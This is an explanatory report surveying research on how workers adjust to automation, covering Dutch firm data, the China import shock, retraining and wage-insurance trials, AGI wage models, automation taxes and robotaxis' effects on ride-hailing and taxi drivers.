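Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, separated automation from the many other causes of mass layoffs, using Dutch records covering 35,567 firms between 2000 and 2016. Dutch firms report what they pay outside specialists for automation, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. Bessen and colleagues looked for years in which a firm spent at least three times its usual share of costs on these services, and found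 them at 29 per cent of the firms. They compared workers at these firms with workers on similar pay, in the same sector, whose employers automated at other times.

Workers with at least three years at a firm lost about 1 per cent of their annual earnings in the year it spent on automation, and the loss grew to 3 per cent by the fifth year. The five-year total was 10 per cent of one year's earnings, or about €4,000, and benefits replaced 15 per cent of it. The total is 9 per cent in the study's published version (2025). Older workers and those at small firms lost most. Investments in computers caused no such losses.

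More people left the automating firms, but gradually. In the fifth year, 12.5 per cent of the remaining long-serving workers left, compared with 8.8 per cent in the comparison group. Automation reduced the average worker's employment by about 13 days over the five years. Daily pay hardly changed for those in work, whereas Dutch workers who go through mass layoffs end up on lower pay.

A loss of a tenth of a year's earnings is much smaller than the 1.4 years in the American study, but it is an average over everyone at the firm, including people who kept their jobs. If the whole loss fell on an extra tenth of the workforce who had to leave, each of them would have lost about a year's pay. The Dutch figures also describe automation at an ordinary pace, with fewer than a third of firms making a big push to automate in 17 years. A worker who left one of these firms could usually apply to others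 that were not automating at the time.

### A fast shock: imports from China

The best-measured case of a faster and larger disruption is the growth of Chinese exports after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Most economists had expected American workers to adjust easily by moving to other industries or regions. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) links employer and worker records to track what happened up to 2019, both to the places that made competing goods and to the people who had worked there.

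They divided the country into local labour markets and measured how exposed each one's industries were to Chinese competition. The table gives the effect of one standard deviation more exposure, roughly the gap between a hard-hit area and an average one. The first three rows are percentages of the area's working-age population in 2000.

| Effect of greater exposure, percentage points | By 2010 | By 2019 |
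|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age adults in work | −1.4 | about −1 |

In the first decade, new jobs replaced only about 60 per cent of those lost in manufacturing. After 2010 other employment grew quickly, and by 2019 the exposed areas had gained more jobs than they had lost. But their population had grown even faster, so a smaller share of adults was in work.

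The new jobs also differed from those lost. More than half of the gains were in health and education, followed by shops and restaurants. The lowest-paid third of the national earnings scale accounted for 62 per cent of the net increase in jobs, and the highest-paid third for only 6 per cent. Employment among people without degrees did not begin to recover until 2015.

The new jobs went largely to women, graduates, Hispanic Americans and immigrants, many of whom had been children in 2000, rather than to former factory workers. For every 100 people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000, greater exposure moved about 2.5 into local jobs outside manufacturing by 2019, a small number compared with the growth in those jobs.

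Employment among the original manufacturing workers was about one percentage point lower in 2010, but most of that gap had closed by 2019. The damage to their careers lasted. Workers who had started in the bottom or middle third of earnings were less likely to reach the top third, even if they stayed in manufacturing. Autor and colleagues' summary, that places recovered while workers did not, is therefore right about job quality but a little too strong about employment.

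The shock was surprisingly slow on average. A loss of 1.4 points is about one in seven manufacturing jobs, or 0.8 per cent a year over 19 years, on top of the sector's general decline. Normal attrition would have covered that if the losses had been spread evenly. But over 90 per cent of them came in the most exposed third of manufacturing, which includes textiles, furniture and electronics, and often a whole factory closed at once.

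### Would automation be gentler or harsher?

Some features of the China shock make it look worse than automation. When imports replace a factory's goods, production leaves town, whereas a firm that automates stays and may expand. In *Firm-Level Automation* (2020), Bessen and colleagues found that Dutch firms that automated grew faster than those that didn't, though their hiring slowed around the time they automated. Trade did less damage where it brought new customers. Germany and Switzerland, which sold much more to China, lost fewer manufacturing jobs than the United States and Britain.

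Automation by AI could also be harder on workers than Chinese import competition was for other reasons. Chinese factories competed in goods, so American hospitals, schools and shops could keep hiring. General AI models would leave office workers fewer other jobs to move into. Graduates took more than 95 per cent of the net job gains in the areas exposed to Chinese competition, and graduate jobs are among those where AI can do the largest share of the work. The local recovery came after growth in Chinese competition had peaked, and there may be no such pause if the range of tasks that can be automated keeps growing.

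Office workers are spread more evenly across the country than textile mill workers were. An accountant who loses a job to software is therefore less likely to live in a town where many others have lost the same kind of job.

### Changing jobs, moving house, growing up

Displaced workers adjust fastest by taking a different kind of job nearby, as most of the factory workers who adjusted did. This switch can take only weeks, but it is expensive because they leave their experience behind. Workers who change occupation after a layoff initially lose more than twice as much pay as those who stay in the same one.

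The China shock made manufacturing workers less likely to move to jobs elsewhere, although economic models have long relied on displaced workers recovering by moving to places with more jobs. For every 100 original manufacturing workers, greater exposure left 1.6 fewer in jobs elsewhere by 2019. Low-paid workers in particular became more likely to stay where they were. Some young people did leave: the population aged 18 to 24 fell by 1 to 2 per cent in the first five or six years, but it had recovered by 2010. In the older industrial cities of the Midwest and Northeast, the population often began to shrink only decades after industry did.

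Adjustment is gentlest when young people choose other work. Autor and colleagues attribute most of the decline in manufacturing jobs to young people who would once have gone into well-paid factory work, with about as many now taking well-paid jobs in other sectors. German industry adjusted to robots in much the same way. But this takes a generation, because if a career lasts 45 years, retirement alone replaces only about 2 per cent of the workforce each year.

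### Does retraining work?

Retraining could make changing occupation quicker and less costly. The best evidence comes from trials that offer training places at random, so that people who get an offer and those who don't are alike on average.

The largest gains come from sectoral programmes, which prepare people for specific jobs that local employers are trying to fill, often in health care or information technology. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed four trials of these programmes with 6,465 participants in total. The gains below are averages over everyone offered a place, whether or not they finished.

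| Trial | Length of training | Earnings gain in second year | Latest gain measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study | 2 to about 20 weeks | 29% | None later |
| WorkAdvance | 2 to 32 weeks | 14% | 12% after about six years |
| Year Up | One year, half of it an internship | 39% | 34% in year five |
| Project Quest | One to three years | Slightly negative | 15% in year eleven |

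The gains came mostly from better-paid jobs, since the effect on employment faded within a few years. Results varied by programme, and one of the four WorkAdvance providers barely raised earnings. Year Up's net cost was about $23,000 a person, and its benefits exceeded that within five years.

General programmes, such as the main federal schemes, bring smaller gains than the best sectoral ones, according to Katz and colleagues. Schochet and McConnell, in *Impacts of Training and Intensive Services*, describe a national trial of the federal schemes that assigned over 34,000 job seekers in 28 areas to three levels of help. D'Amico, Dunham and colleagues (2015) found in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* that intensive help from staff, such as individual advice, raised earnings by 7 to 20 per cent over the follow-up period.

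The results do not justify expecting a 30 per cent gain for a laid-off accountant of 55, because the sectoral programmes served mainly low-paid people without degrees, and Year Up took only those aged 18 to 24. Providers also screened applicants with interviews and sometimes reading and mathematics tests. Programme staff have to know which jobs will be in demand, which is harder when AI is changing the jobs. Several of the successful courses led to work in information technology.

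### Paying people to take a worse job

Many displaced workers earn less in their new jobs, and wage insurance makes up part of the difference. An American scheme for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade offered workers aged 50 or over up to half the gap between their old and new pay for two years. Someone whose pay fell from $40,000 to $32,000 could get up to $4,000 a year.

In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) studied wage insurance using records of 76,500 workers. The age limit of 50 provided something close to a randomised trial, because people who lose their jobs just before and just after turning 50 are otherwise much alike. Rules for disability benefits also change at 50, so the researchers subtracted the jump in outcomes at that age among workers whose firms had applied to the trade scheme and failed to qualify.

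Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. Over four years, they spent nearly four months less out of work and earned about $18,000 more, or roughly a quarter, excluding the subsidy. The employment effect disappeared after four years. The scheme did not make people more likely to change industry, so it sped up their return to work without steering them towards growing sectors. Hyman and colleagues estimate that it more than paid for itself through higher taxes and lower unemployment benefits.

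A subsidy's rules matter a great deal. Canada tested a more generous subsidy in a randomised trial in five cities. It covered 75 per cent of the gap between old and new earnings but had only modest effects. Participants had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and many could not.

These results come from programmes that each reached thousands of people, whereas a bad recession displaces millions. If a government subsidised or trained a large share of job seekers, some of them would take vacancies that others would have filled. Katz and colleagues describe a randomised trial of job-search help for young people in France that found substantial effects of this kind where unemployment was high, but none where it was low.

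## At what speed does automation outrun adjustment?

Displaced workers recover more slowly when many others are also looking for work, so the speed of automation matters as well as its extent. Suppose an occupation has 1,000,000 workers and 2.5 per cent of them retire each year. If demand for their labour falls by 2.5 per cent a year, employers can shrink the workforce without laying anyone off, by not replacing people who retire. The occupation would halve in about 27 years if the retirement rate stayed constant. It might take nearer 20, because the workforce ages when nobody is hired, and a larger share then retires each year. The change would still affect young people, because those who would have filled 25,000 vacancies in the first year would have to look elsewhere.

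If demand falls by 10 per cent a year, the occupation halves in under 7 years. Employers need 100,000 fewer people in the first year. Retirement removes 25,000, and employers lay off the other 75,000. The number out of work at any time is roughly the yearly layoffs multiplied by the years each person takes to find a job. If finding a job takes six months, about 37,500 people are out of work at any time.

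The table changes one assumption at a time. All the figures are illustrative.

| Demand falls 10 per cent a year, and... | Laid off in first year | Out of work at a time |
|---|---|---|
| people need six months to find a job | 75,000 | 37,500 |
| they need three months | 75,000 | 18,750 |
| they need a year | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| they need six months, but 2.7 per cent of workers also change occupation by choice each year | 48,000 | 24,000 |
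| they need six months, but 7.2 per cent also change occupation by choice | 3,000 | 1,500 |

The voluntary exit rate makes the most difference, and economists use very different values for it. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, assume that 10 per cent of American workers changed occupation each year around 1980, and also try 7.2 per cent to reflect more recent decades. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, infer from the pay of routine workers that only 2.7 per cent a year left routine work. The higher figures include clerks who move to a similar job for better pay. Such a move doesn't help when automation hits related occupations together, so the lower figure is probably the better guide in that case.

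Suppose automation hits 40 such occupations at once, or about a quarter of American jobs. Without voluntary exits, employers lay off 3 million people in the first year. If each needs six months to find work, about 1.5 million are unemployed at any time, which adds a little under one percentage point to the unemployment rate. If each needs two years, nearly 6 million are unemployed by the end of the second year, which adds more than three points. Searches would probably take longer than six months, because so many people would be competing for the same vacancies.

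### When the queue gets longer

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models a wait that grows with the number of people waiting. Displaced workers need instructors, course places, credentials and advice, all of which are in limited supply. The number who complete the move to new work each year is

Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

where U is the number of people in the queue, Z is the most the system can handle in a year, and ρ is the rate at which people would get through if there were no queue. Suppose Z is 100,000 and ρ is 2, so that a person with no competition needs six months on average. With 10,000 people in the queue, the average wait is still under seven months. With 200,000, it is about two years.

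As the wait lengthens, more people leave the labour force, for example by claiming disability benefits or retiring early. Those who do move into the growing sector arrive at about the same time, which lowers wages there and makes the wait less worthwhile.

Levy Yeyati compares two paths that end with the same amount of automation, about 35 per cent of all work, judging by his figures. On the slow path, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level, and at its peak it displaces about 2.6 per cent of the workforce a year. On the fast path, the same rise takes 4.4 years, and peak displacement is nearly 9 per cent a year. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good is 8 per cent on the slow path and 26 per cent on the fast one.

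Levy Yeyati takes the 8 per cent from data on displaced workers, so the model's own result is the tripling. That result depends on his assumption that capacity stays fixed at the slow path's peak. A government that added capacity in advance could avoid some of the damage, though training colleges and their staff take years to build up.

Firms also have a reason to automate too soon, because they don't pay for the longer wait their layoffs cause for others in the queue. Levy Yeyati estimates that one extra layoff at the peak of the slow path costs those people a combined 1.29 years of average earnings.

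### Workers or generations?

Some displaced workers would struggle to move even if there were no queue, because the growing jobs require skills they don't have. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares how American men responded to two waves of technology. After 1900, innovations such as electricity and assembly lines raised demand for machinists and toolmakers. Relative employment in these occupations grew quickly between 1900 and 1920, and older and younger men contributed about equally to the growth. After 1980, information technology raised demand for scientists, instructors and managers. Their relative pay rose quickly, but their relative employment hardly changed for twenty years. When it did rise, younger men accounted for all of the increase.

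Adão and his co-authors explain the difference by skill specificity, meaning how much the skills a new technology requires differ from those workers already use. In their model, workers differ in how productive they are with each of two technologies, and each new generation chooses what to learn with future wages in mind. When one technology improves, pay rises in the work that uses it. If that work resembles other work, older workers move into it and the pay gap soon narrows. If it requires very different skills, they stay where they are, the gap widens, and the high pay attracts young people who are still choosing a career. Employment then adjusts only as fast as new generations replace old ones.

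This explanation rests on two episodes, and much else about America changed between 1900 and 1980. But Adão and colleagues also compared the tasks directly, and found that other occupations in 1900 had more in common with factory work than other occupations in 1980 had with computer-intensive work. If they are right, how fast a labour market can adjust depends on the technology. Adjustment to AI could be fast if it helps people without much training do skilled work, or slow if the jobs that grow take years to learn.

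Slow adjustment through new generations also requires jobs in which beginners can learn. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) model an economy in which people acquire the experience for senior work by doing junior tasks. Automating the junior tasks may then disrupt the training of the next generation.

### Can new work keep pace?

The main theoretical reason to expect that adjustment can keep pace with automation is Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument that a burst of automation corrects itself. In their model, inventors automate existing tasks or create new ones, depending on which is more profitable. Automation makes labour cheaper, which draws inventors towards creating new tasks until labour's share of income settles again.

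The result describes where the economy ends up, but getting there could take longer than a working life, since people have to invent the new tasks and firms have to build businesses around them. The result also depends on people starting with an advantage in the new tasks.

Susskind models a kind of capital that does tasks in place of people and can keep spreading to more of them. As this capital accumulates, people are left with fewer tasks and their wages fall, eventually towards zero. Acemoglu and Restrepo reach a different result because new tasks in their model keep creating work for people.

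In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) calculate how fast automation can proceed before it harms wages. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can. Their model ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assumes that the automation frontier moves steadily up the ranking. Machines and people are interchangeable in tasks below the frontier, and only people can do those above it. The economy needs every kind of task, so a shortage of one holds back the rest.

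In this model, automation raises wages by putting plentiful capital to work on more tasks, which increases output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But it also lowers wages by crowding people into fewer tasks. With a fixed amount of capital, wages rise at first and then fall, sometimes abruptly. In one example with ten units of capital for every unit of labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85 per cent. Decades in which automation raised wages are therefore weak evidence that the next stage will raise them too.

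Investment pushes wages back up, because more capital makes labour scarce again. The outcome depends on a race between the two. If machines take over the remaining human tasks at a faster rate than capital can grow in the long run, wages collapse to what a machine earns for the same work, and stay there. In Korinek and Suh's main calibration, capital can grow by 18 per cent a year. Their formulas then give these results:

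| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run growth of wages |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 5% | 10% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 12% | 12% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

Faster automation is better for workers up to 9 per cent and worse beyond that. The exact figures are not forecasts, since no rich economy has capital growing at anything like 18 per cent a year. If capital could grow by only 4 per cent, the same formulas would put the best speed for wages at 2 per cent and the collapse at 4 per cent.

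The table also assumes that some human tasks will always be too complex to automate. Korinek and Suh simulate what happens if machines can do every task after 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before then. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation takes over a large share of tasks but leaves many hard ones. Wages collapse, then start growing again around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. This temporary collapse is close to what Keynes meant by a temporary phase of maladjustment.

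In Korinek and Suh's model, workers change tasks instantly and at no cost, so nobody is unemployed. The model shows that automation can outrun investment, which is a different danger from outrunning workers' ability to change jobs. Korinek and Suh suggest adding adjustment costs. In the real economy, the two dangers would probably make each other worse, because workers would be changing jobs while wages fell.

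### What is a wage worth after AGI?

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, asks what wages would be once computers can do all essential work. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Some work, probably including producing energy and advancing science, is a bottleneck, meaning the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Other work, such as hospitality or the arts, is "supplementary", and the economy can grow without more of it.

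Restrepo finds that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them and may keep some supplementary work to themselves. A person's wage then cannot exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace them, just as the price of computers caps the routine wage in the 2003 model. Wages stay above zero because computing power always has other uses, but they stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

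He also proves that total wages are never lower than before AGI. Any group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in an efficient economy their work must be worth at least that much. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land and energy, it has to compete with AI for them, and the proof no longer holds for wages alone.

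Korinek and Suh's wage collapse is consistent with this result. Restrepo compares total wages with those in an economy where computers do no work, and in Korinek and Suh's main model wages collapse to exactly the level they would have without automation. Workers as a group end up no poorer than if machines had never existed, but they may be much poorer than when wages peaked. Restrepo's result also covers only total wages, so individual workers can still lose a great deal.

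The speed of the transition depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each kind of work gradually, as it becomes worth the cost. Workers have time to move, and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful but the methods still have to be invented, each invention lets firms automate a set of tasks at once. Some people's pay then drops suddenly, and even total wages can fall for a time. A shortage of chips would therefore protect workers during the transition.

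### Why firms might automate too fast

A painful transition may still be worthwhile, so nothing so far shows that a government should slow automation. Beraja and Zorzi give a reason to slow it that doesn't depend on caring about inequality. In their model, displaced workers can't borrow, have to wait for a chance to change occupation, may be unemployed while they move, and become 18 per cent less productive when they do.

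Suppose a machinist's pay drops from $40,000 to $30,000, and he expects it to recover to $38,000 once he has settled into other work. No bank will lend to him against his later pay, so he needs money much more now than later. The firm that automates his job compares present and future profits at the market interest rate, which doesn't reflect his greater need for money now. Delaying the machine by a few years would cost the firm little and help him a lot. Because firms overlook this, they automate too much and too early.

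Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to the decline of American routine jobs since 1980. In it, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years without intervention and in 22 years with the best tax on investment in automation. The tax starts at about 5 per cent, rises to about 7 per cent within a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 per cent more consumption, other workers lose 0.19 per cent and later generations lose 0.08 per cent. Society as a whole gains 0.20 per cent.

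The case for slowing automation depends on displaced workers being unable to borrow and on the government being unable to give them enough money directly. Beraja and Zorzi note that AI for language tends to affect better-paid people, who can borrow more easily, which weakens the case for slowing it. But they find that the gains from intervening are larger when pay gaps open faster than they did after 1980.

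Lehr and Restrepo arrive at a similar policy, mainly out of concern for the people who lose from automation. In their model, a worker in an automated job earns exactly what the machine would cost, tax included, so taxing the machine raises the worker's pay. A small tax costs the economy very little because firms give up only the machines that were barely cheaper than people, while everyone still in the automated job benefits. As the tax rises, firms also give up machines that save a lot, and the cost to the economy grows.

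Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best tax on the automation of routine jobs would have been 7.5 to 10 per cent between 1985 and 1995, and would then have fallen gradually, reaching 1 per cent in 2020 at the earliest. The tax would have eliminated the affected workers' overall losses. The result depends mostly on how quickly workers leave disrupted jobs. If they leave at 2.7 per cent a year, half are still there after about 26 years. Lehr and Restrepo also applied the model to Colombia, which cut its tariffs sharply within two years from 1990. They found that such a fast reform would have made sense only if workers could leave the affected industries at 20 per cent a year, but they estimated the rate at 3 per cent.

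Other models also support temporary taxes. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, found it best to tax robots while the current generations of routine workers are still in the workforce, but found no reason to do so once those workers have retired.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that firms that automate reduce demand for each other's products. Suppose a worker costs $100 and the machine that replaces them costs $30, so the firm saves $70. The displaced worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost income and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 of sales. With ten equal firms, the one that automates loses only $3.50 of those sales. Each firm therefore automates almost twice as much as would be best for all ten, and even their owners end up poorer. In the model, only a tax on automation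 fully corrects this. Retraining helps only partly, and a universal basic income doesn't change the firms' incentive to automate.

This trap exists only if adjustment is slow or incomplete. If displaced workers found equally well-paid work at once, the industry would lose no sales. The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their extra profit in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that relaxing this assumption reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. They don't model a central bank, which would normally cut interest rates when spending is weak.

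### What slowing down would cost

The main objection to slowing automation is that it gives up output. Korinek and Suh calculate the effects of a government limiting automation to keep wages growing as fast as possible, in a scenario where machines could otherwise do everything within 20 years. The limits start to matter around year 14. Wages then keep rising instead of collapsing, and the economy loses little at first, but eventually it forgoes almost 100 per cent of what it could have produced. With losses that large, it would be cheaper to let the machines work and share the proceeds.

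The disagreement is mainly about whether governments would share the gains from automation. Beraja and Zorzi, like Lehr and Restrepo, find taxes on automation worthwhile because they assume that governments can't easily identify and compensate the people it has hurt. If governments could, direct payments would help those people without making production less efficient. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that matching the benefit of their tax would take about $20,000 for the average automated worker, which in total would cost far more than America spends on helping workers displaced by trade.

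Slowing the use of machines is also different from slowing their invention. Lehr and Restrepo found no gain from slower technological progress for either the automation of routine jobs or competition from China, even when the government imposed no tax. A tax mostly discourages the machines that save little and raises revenue for the government to hand out, whereas slower progress makes every machine worse. Their case for a temporary tax therefore does not support pausing AI development, at least as far as jobs are concerned.

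The best speed also depends on how much AI raises productivity. In Levy Yeyati's comparison, the fast path is better than the slow one for overall welfare if automation eventually raises labour productivity by more than 7.2 per cent, and for market output if the gain is more than 12 per cent. People who expect AI to transform the economy expect far larger gains, so on this calculation they should want it sooner, provided it doesn't also displace far more people. Slowing down makes most sense for machines that replace people without doing the work much better. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo make a related case for an automation tax in the United States. They argue that the last tasks firms automate add little to productivity but still displace workers.

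Governments have already tried taxing automation more heavily on a small scale. South Korea reduced its tax credits for automation, and Nevada taxes transport companies that use autonomous vehicles. A driverless car clearly replaces a driver, but office software is harder to classify. One accountancy firm may use an AI subscription to take on more clients while another uses the same subscription to stop hiring juniors, and a tax on the subscription would apply to both.

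## What has happened to drivers where robotaxis operate?

Taxi and ride-hailing drivers provide the most direct test of the claim that automation displaces workers faster than they can adjust. Robotaxis are taking over their work one city at a time, so researchers can compare drivers in cities with robotaxis to drivers elsewhere.

### Who drives for a living

Uber paid about 8.8 million drivers worldwide $20.8 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review. That is about $790 a month each, so many must drive part-time or live in low-wage countries. China had 7 million registered ride-hailing drivers in August 2024, up from 4.4 million two years earlier, and many of them drove as a last resort, according to a Reuters story in the Inquirer. London has nearly 15,000 black-cab drivers and 105,000 private-hire drivers, according to The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming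 for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026). The United States has about 2.2 million heavy-truck drivers.

Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024), in *Driving the Gig Economy*, used tax records to follow self-employed American taxi and ride-hailing drivers from 2010 to 2016. Of those who started driving in 2013, 31 per cent were born in the United States and 15 per cent were women. Of those who started in 2016, when Uber had spread to most large cities, 58 per cent were born in the United States and 25 per cent were women. Three-quarters of the 2016 starters also had a job with an employer that year. They earned an average of $2,110 from driving after expenses, compared with $12,290 for established drivers in 2011.

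Someone who drives a few hours a week alongside another job can stop without much harm, and many ride-hailing drivers quit within a year anyway. A platform can therefore shrink its workforce quickly by recruiting less. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in June 2026 that the company was already recruiting fewer drivers in Atlanta and Austin, where Waymo operates, partly to protect the earnings of existing drivers. Adjusting is much harder for a full-time driver with a car loan and no other job.

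### Drivers' pay in robotaxi cities

Most of the evidence on pay comes from Gridwise, whose app records drivers' work across several platforms. The company sells its data to the industry, and economists also use it. Drivers who install an earnings tracker are probably more committed than average, so Gridwise's figures may not represent casual drivers.

Between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025, trips per hour fell by 5.3 per cent in five areas with robotaxis and by 2.6 per cent nationwide (Gridwise Analytics, 2026). The fall in Los Angeles was close to 10 per cent, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*.

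Gridwise's next report, *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, covers the second quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, and its results look much better for drivers. It focuses on the fee rate, the share of the fare that Uber or Lyft keeps.

| Area | Hourly pay, year to fourth quarter of 2025 | Platforms' fee rate, two years to second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | −3.7% | −3.3% |
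| San Francisco | −1.7% | −46.3% |
| Phoenix | −0.4% | −12.9% |
| Austin | Did not fall | −18.4% |
| Atlanta | Did not fall | −28.7% |
| Nationwide (fee rate: rest of the country) | +1.8% | +6.9% |

In San Francisco, Uber and Lyft's fee rate fell from 19.0 to 10.2 per cent of the fare, while the median fare stayed at $16.95. Drivers earned 16 per cent more per quarter. The companies may have cut their fees because competition with Waymo kept them from raising fares and they still needed enough drivers. Lower fees probably explain only part of the gain. The median fee per trip fell by $1.46, and drivers had been getting at most about $13.85 a trip. If they received the whole cut, their pay per trip would have risen by a tenth or a little more, so the rest of the gain must have come from something else, such as longer hours.

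Both reports can be accurate, because they measure different things. A driver who earns 1.7 per cent less an hour but works 10 per cent more hours takes home about 8 per cent more in a quarter. The reports also cover different periods, and San Francisco's fees may have fallen mostly in 2026. When Uber recruits less, fewer drivers share the work, and the averages no longer include those who quit.

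Gridwise acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these markets, but local drivers often feel sure of the cause. According to The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, some in Austin said that their earnings had dropped by 30 to 40 per cent since Waymo arrived, when it had only about 100 cars there. Quartz reports that in early 2026 Waymo gave roughly 400,000 paid rides a week with a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about 19 rides a day for each car. At that rate, 100 cars would give about 1,900 rides a day, which is probably far too few to take a third of the income of all the drivers in a large metropolitan area.

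The evidence that robotaxis hurt drivers looks strongest in Los Angeles. Gridwise found that ride-hailing drivers there had been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived (Tidmarsh, 2026, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*). Los Angeles also had the smallest fee cut of the five areas, so drivers had little to offset the loss of trips. Yet when the USC Schaeffer Center surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026, only a small minority had used a service like Waymo. Many film and television workers in the survey reported financial strain, and some may have started driving. More drivers competing for the same passengers would reduce trips per hour even without robotaxis.

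### An estimate from Wuhan

Yu and colleagues try to isolate the effect of robotaxis by studying Baidu's Apollo Go in the Chinese city of Wuhan. They collected more than 200,000 daily records of taxi drivers' incomes and compared the change in income among drivers affected by robotaxis with the change among unaffected drivers. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally.

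They found that the robotaxis cut taxi drivers' average daily income by 10.9 per cent in the short run. The drivers they surveyed also reported longer hours, more stress and a stronger desire to find other work. If hours did rise, hourly income fell by more than 10.9 per cent.

This effect is surprisingly large for such a small fleet. In 2024 Wuhan had nearly 500 robotaxis, operating on 35 per cent of its roads, against 18,000 licensed taxis and tens of thousands of ride-hailing cars, according to South China Morning Post's *In Wuhan, driverless taxis offer a peek into the future*. A robotaxi fleet 3 per cent the size of the taxi fleet would not normally take a tenth of its fares. The robotaxis may have competed for the most profitable trips, or undercut taxi fares. But the number of human ride-hailing drivers in China was also growing fast, and if more of them worked in the affected areas,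 the estimate includes some of the effect of their competition.

### Do robotaxis bring in more passengers?

A new service can also make people travel more, and some of the extra demand may go to human drivers. *Beyond Automation* (Shen, Liang and colleagues) studies an Asian ride-hailing platform that introduced robotaxis in one district of a Chinese city in May 2022, at ordinary fares. Customers could request a robotaxi, a car with a driver, or both at once. When they requested both, the platform sent whichever car suited its overall matching, regardless of who the customer was, so chance largely determined who got a robotaxi. The paper compares 5,813 customers who got a robotaxi with 9,407 who requested one but never got one, over four months before and after the launch.

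Customers who had ridden in a robotaxi took 23.2 per cent more rides a week in total, and 10.2 per cent more rides that they had requested only from human drivers. The total increase was only about one extra ride every six weeks, and human-only requests made up two-fifths of it.

Robotaxis must also have taken some trips that human drivers would otherwise have made. In the comparison group, requests for either kind of car led to about 0.06 rides a week, all with human drivers. Even if robotaxis had taken every such trip among the customers who rode in them, human drivers would still have gained slightly, because their other rides rose by 0.07 a week. Robotaxis therefore did not harm this platform's drivers at first.

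Drivers in areas without robotaxis fared less well, as customers took fewer of the platform's rides there. Some of the increase in areas with robotaxis came from people who also used other platforms. The benefit to drivers may also shrink as robotaxi fleets grow, because customers who open the app hoping for a robotaxi will get a human driver less often.

American robotaxi users seem to be some of human drivers' most valuable customers. The data company YipitData looked at 268 Uber riders in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix who first used Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025. In the six months before, they had averaged 18.6 Uber trips, 72 per cent more than riders who never used Waymo.

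### What Uber did to taxi drivers

Taxi drivers faced a similar shock when Uber arrived. Abraham and colleagues studied people who were already driving in 2009 and 2010, and followed them for up to four years after Uber entered their city. Among those who had earned less than $12,000 in 2010, drivers in a city that Uber had entered four years earlier were 6.6 percentage points more likely to leave the industry in a given year. Their likelihood of leaving paid work altogether rose by only somewhat less, so many of them did not find another job. Uber's entry did not make better-paid drivers more likely to leave.

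Drivers who stayed lost income. Four years after Uber's arrival, the lower-paid group earned about $600 a year less than they otherwise would have, and the better-paid group about $1,200 less, or almost 7 per cent. They probably also drove more, by about 80 miles a week according to a rough estimate from their expenses.

These losses occurred in cities that did not limit the number of taxis. In cities with a limit, lower-paid drivers lost nothing and better-paid drivers lost about a third as much. Such limits had probably left many people unable to find a taxi, so Uber could serve new passengers without taking as many from taxis.

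Uber replaced some drivers with others, whereas robotaxis need no driver. Uber also gave laid-off workers a job they could turn to. Few of them had become taxi drivers before, but four years after Uber entered a city, losing a job raised a person's chance of taking up driving by 79 per cent of the average rate. Robotaxis could take this option away, possibly at the same time as AI leaves more office workers needing it.

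### How quickly could driving jobs go?

The research firm S&P Global expects robotaxis to provide about 10 per cent of American ride-hailing trips by 2030 and as many as human drivers by around 2041. If the total number of trips stayed the same, human-driven trips would fall by about 5 per cent a year in the 2030s. Enough ride-hailing drivers leave each year that this decline would not require dismissing anybody. The decline would vary widely between cities, however, and robotaxis may spread faster than S&P forecasts. Waymo's trips quadrupled in 2025, and S&P expects robotaxi rides to cost over 60 per cent less than human-driven ones.

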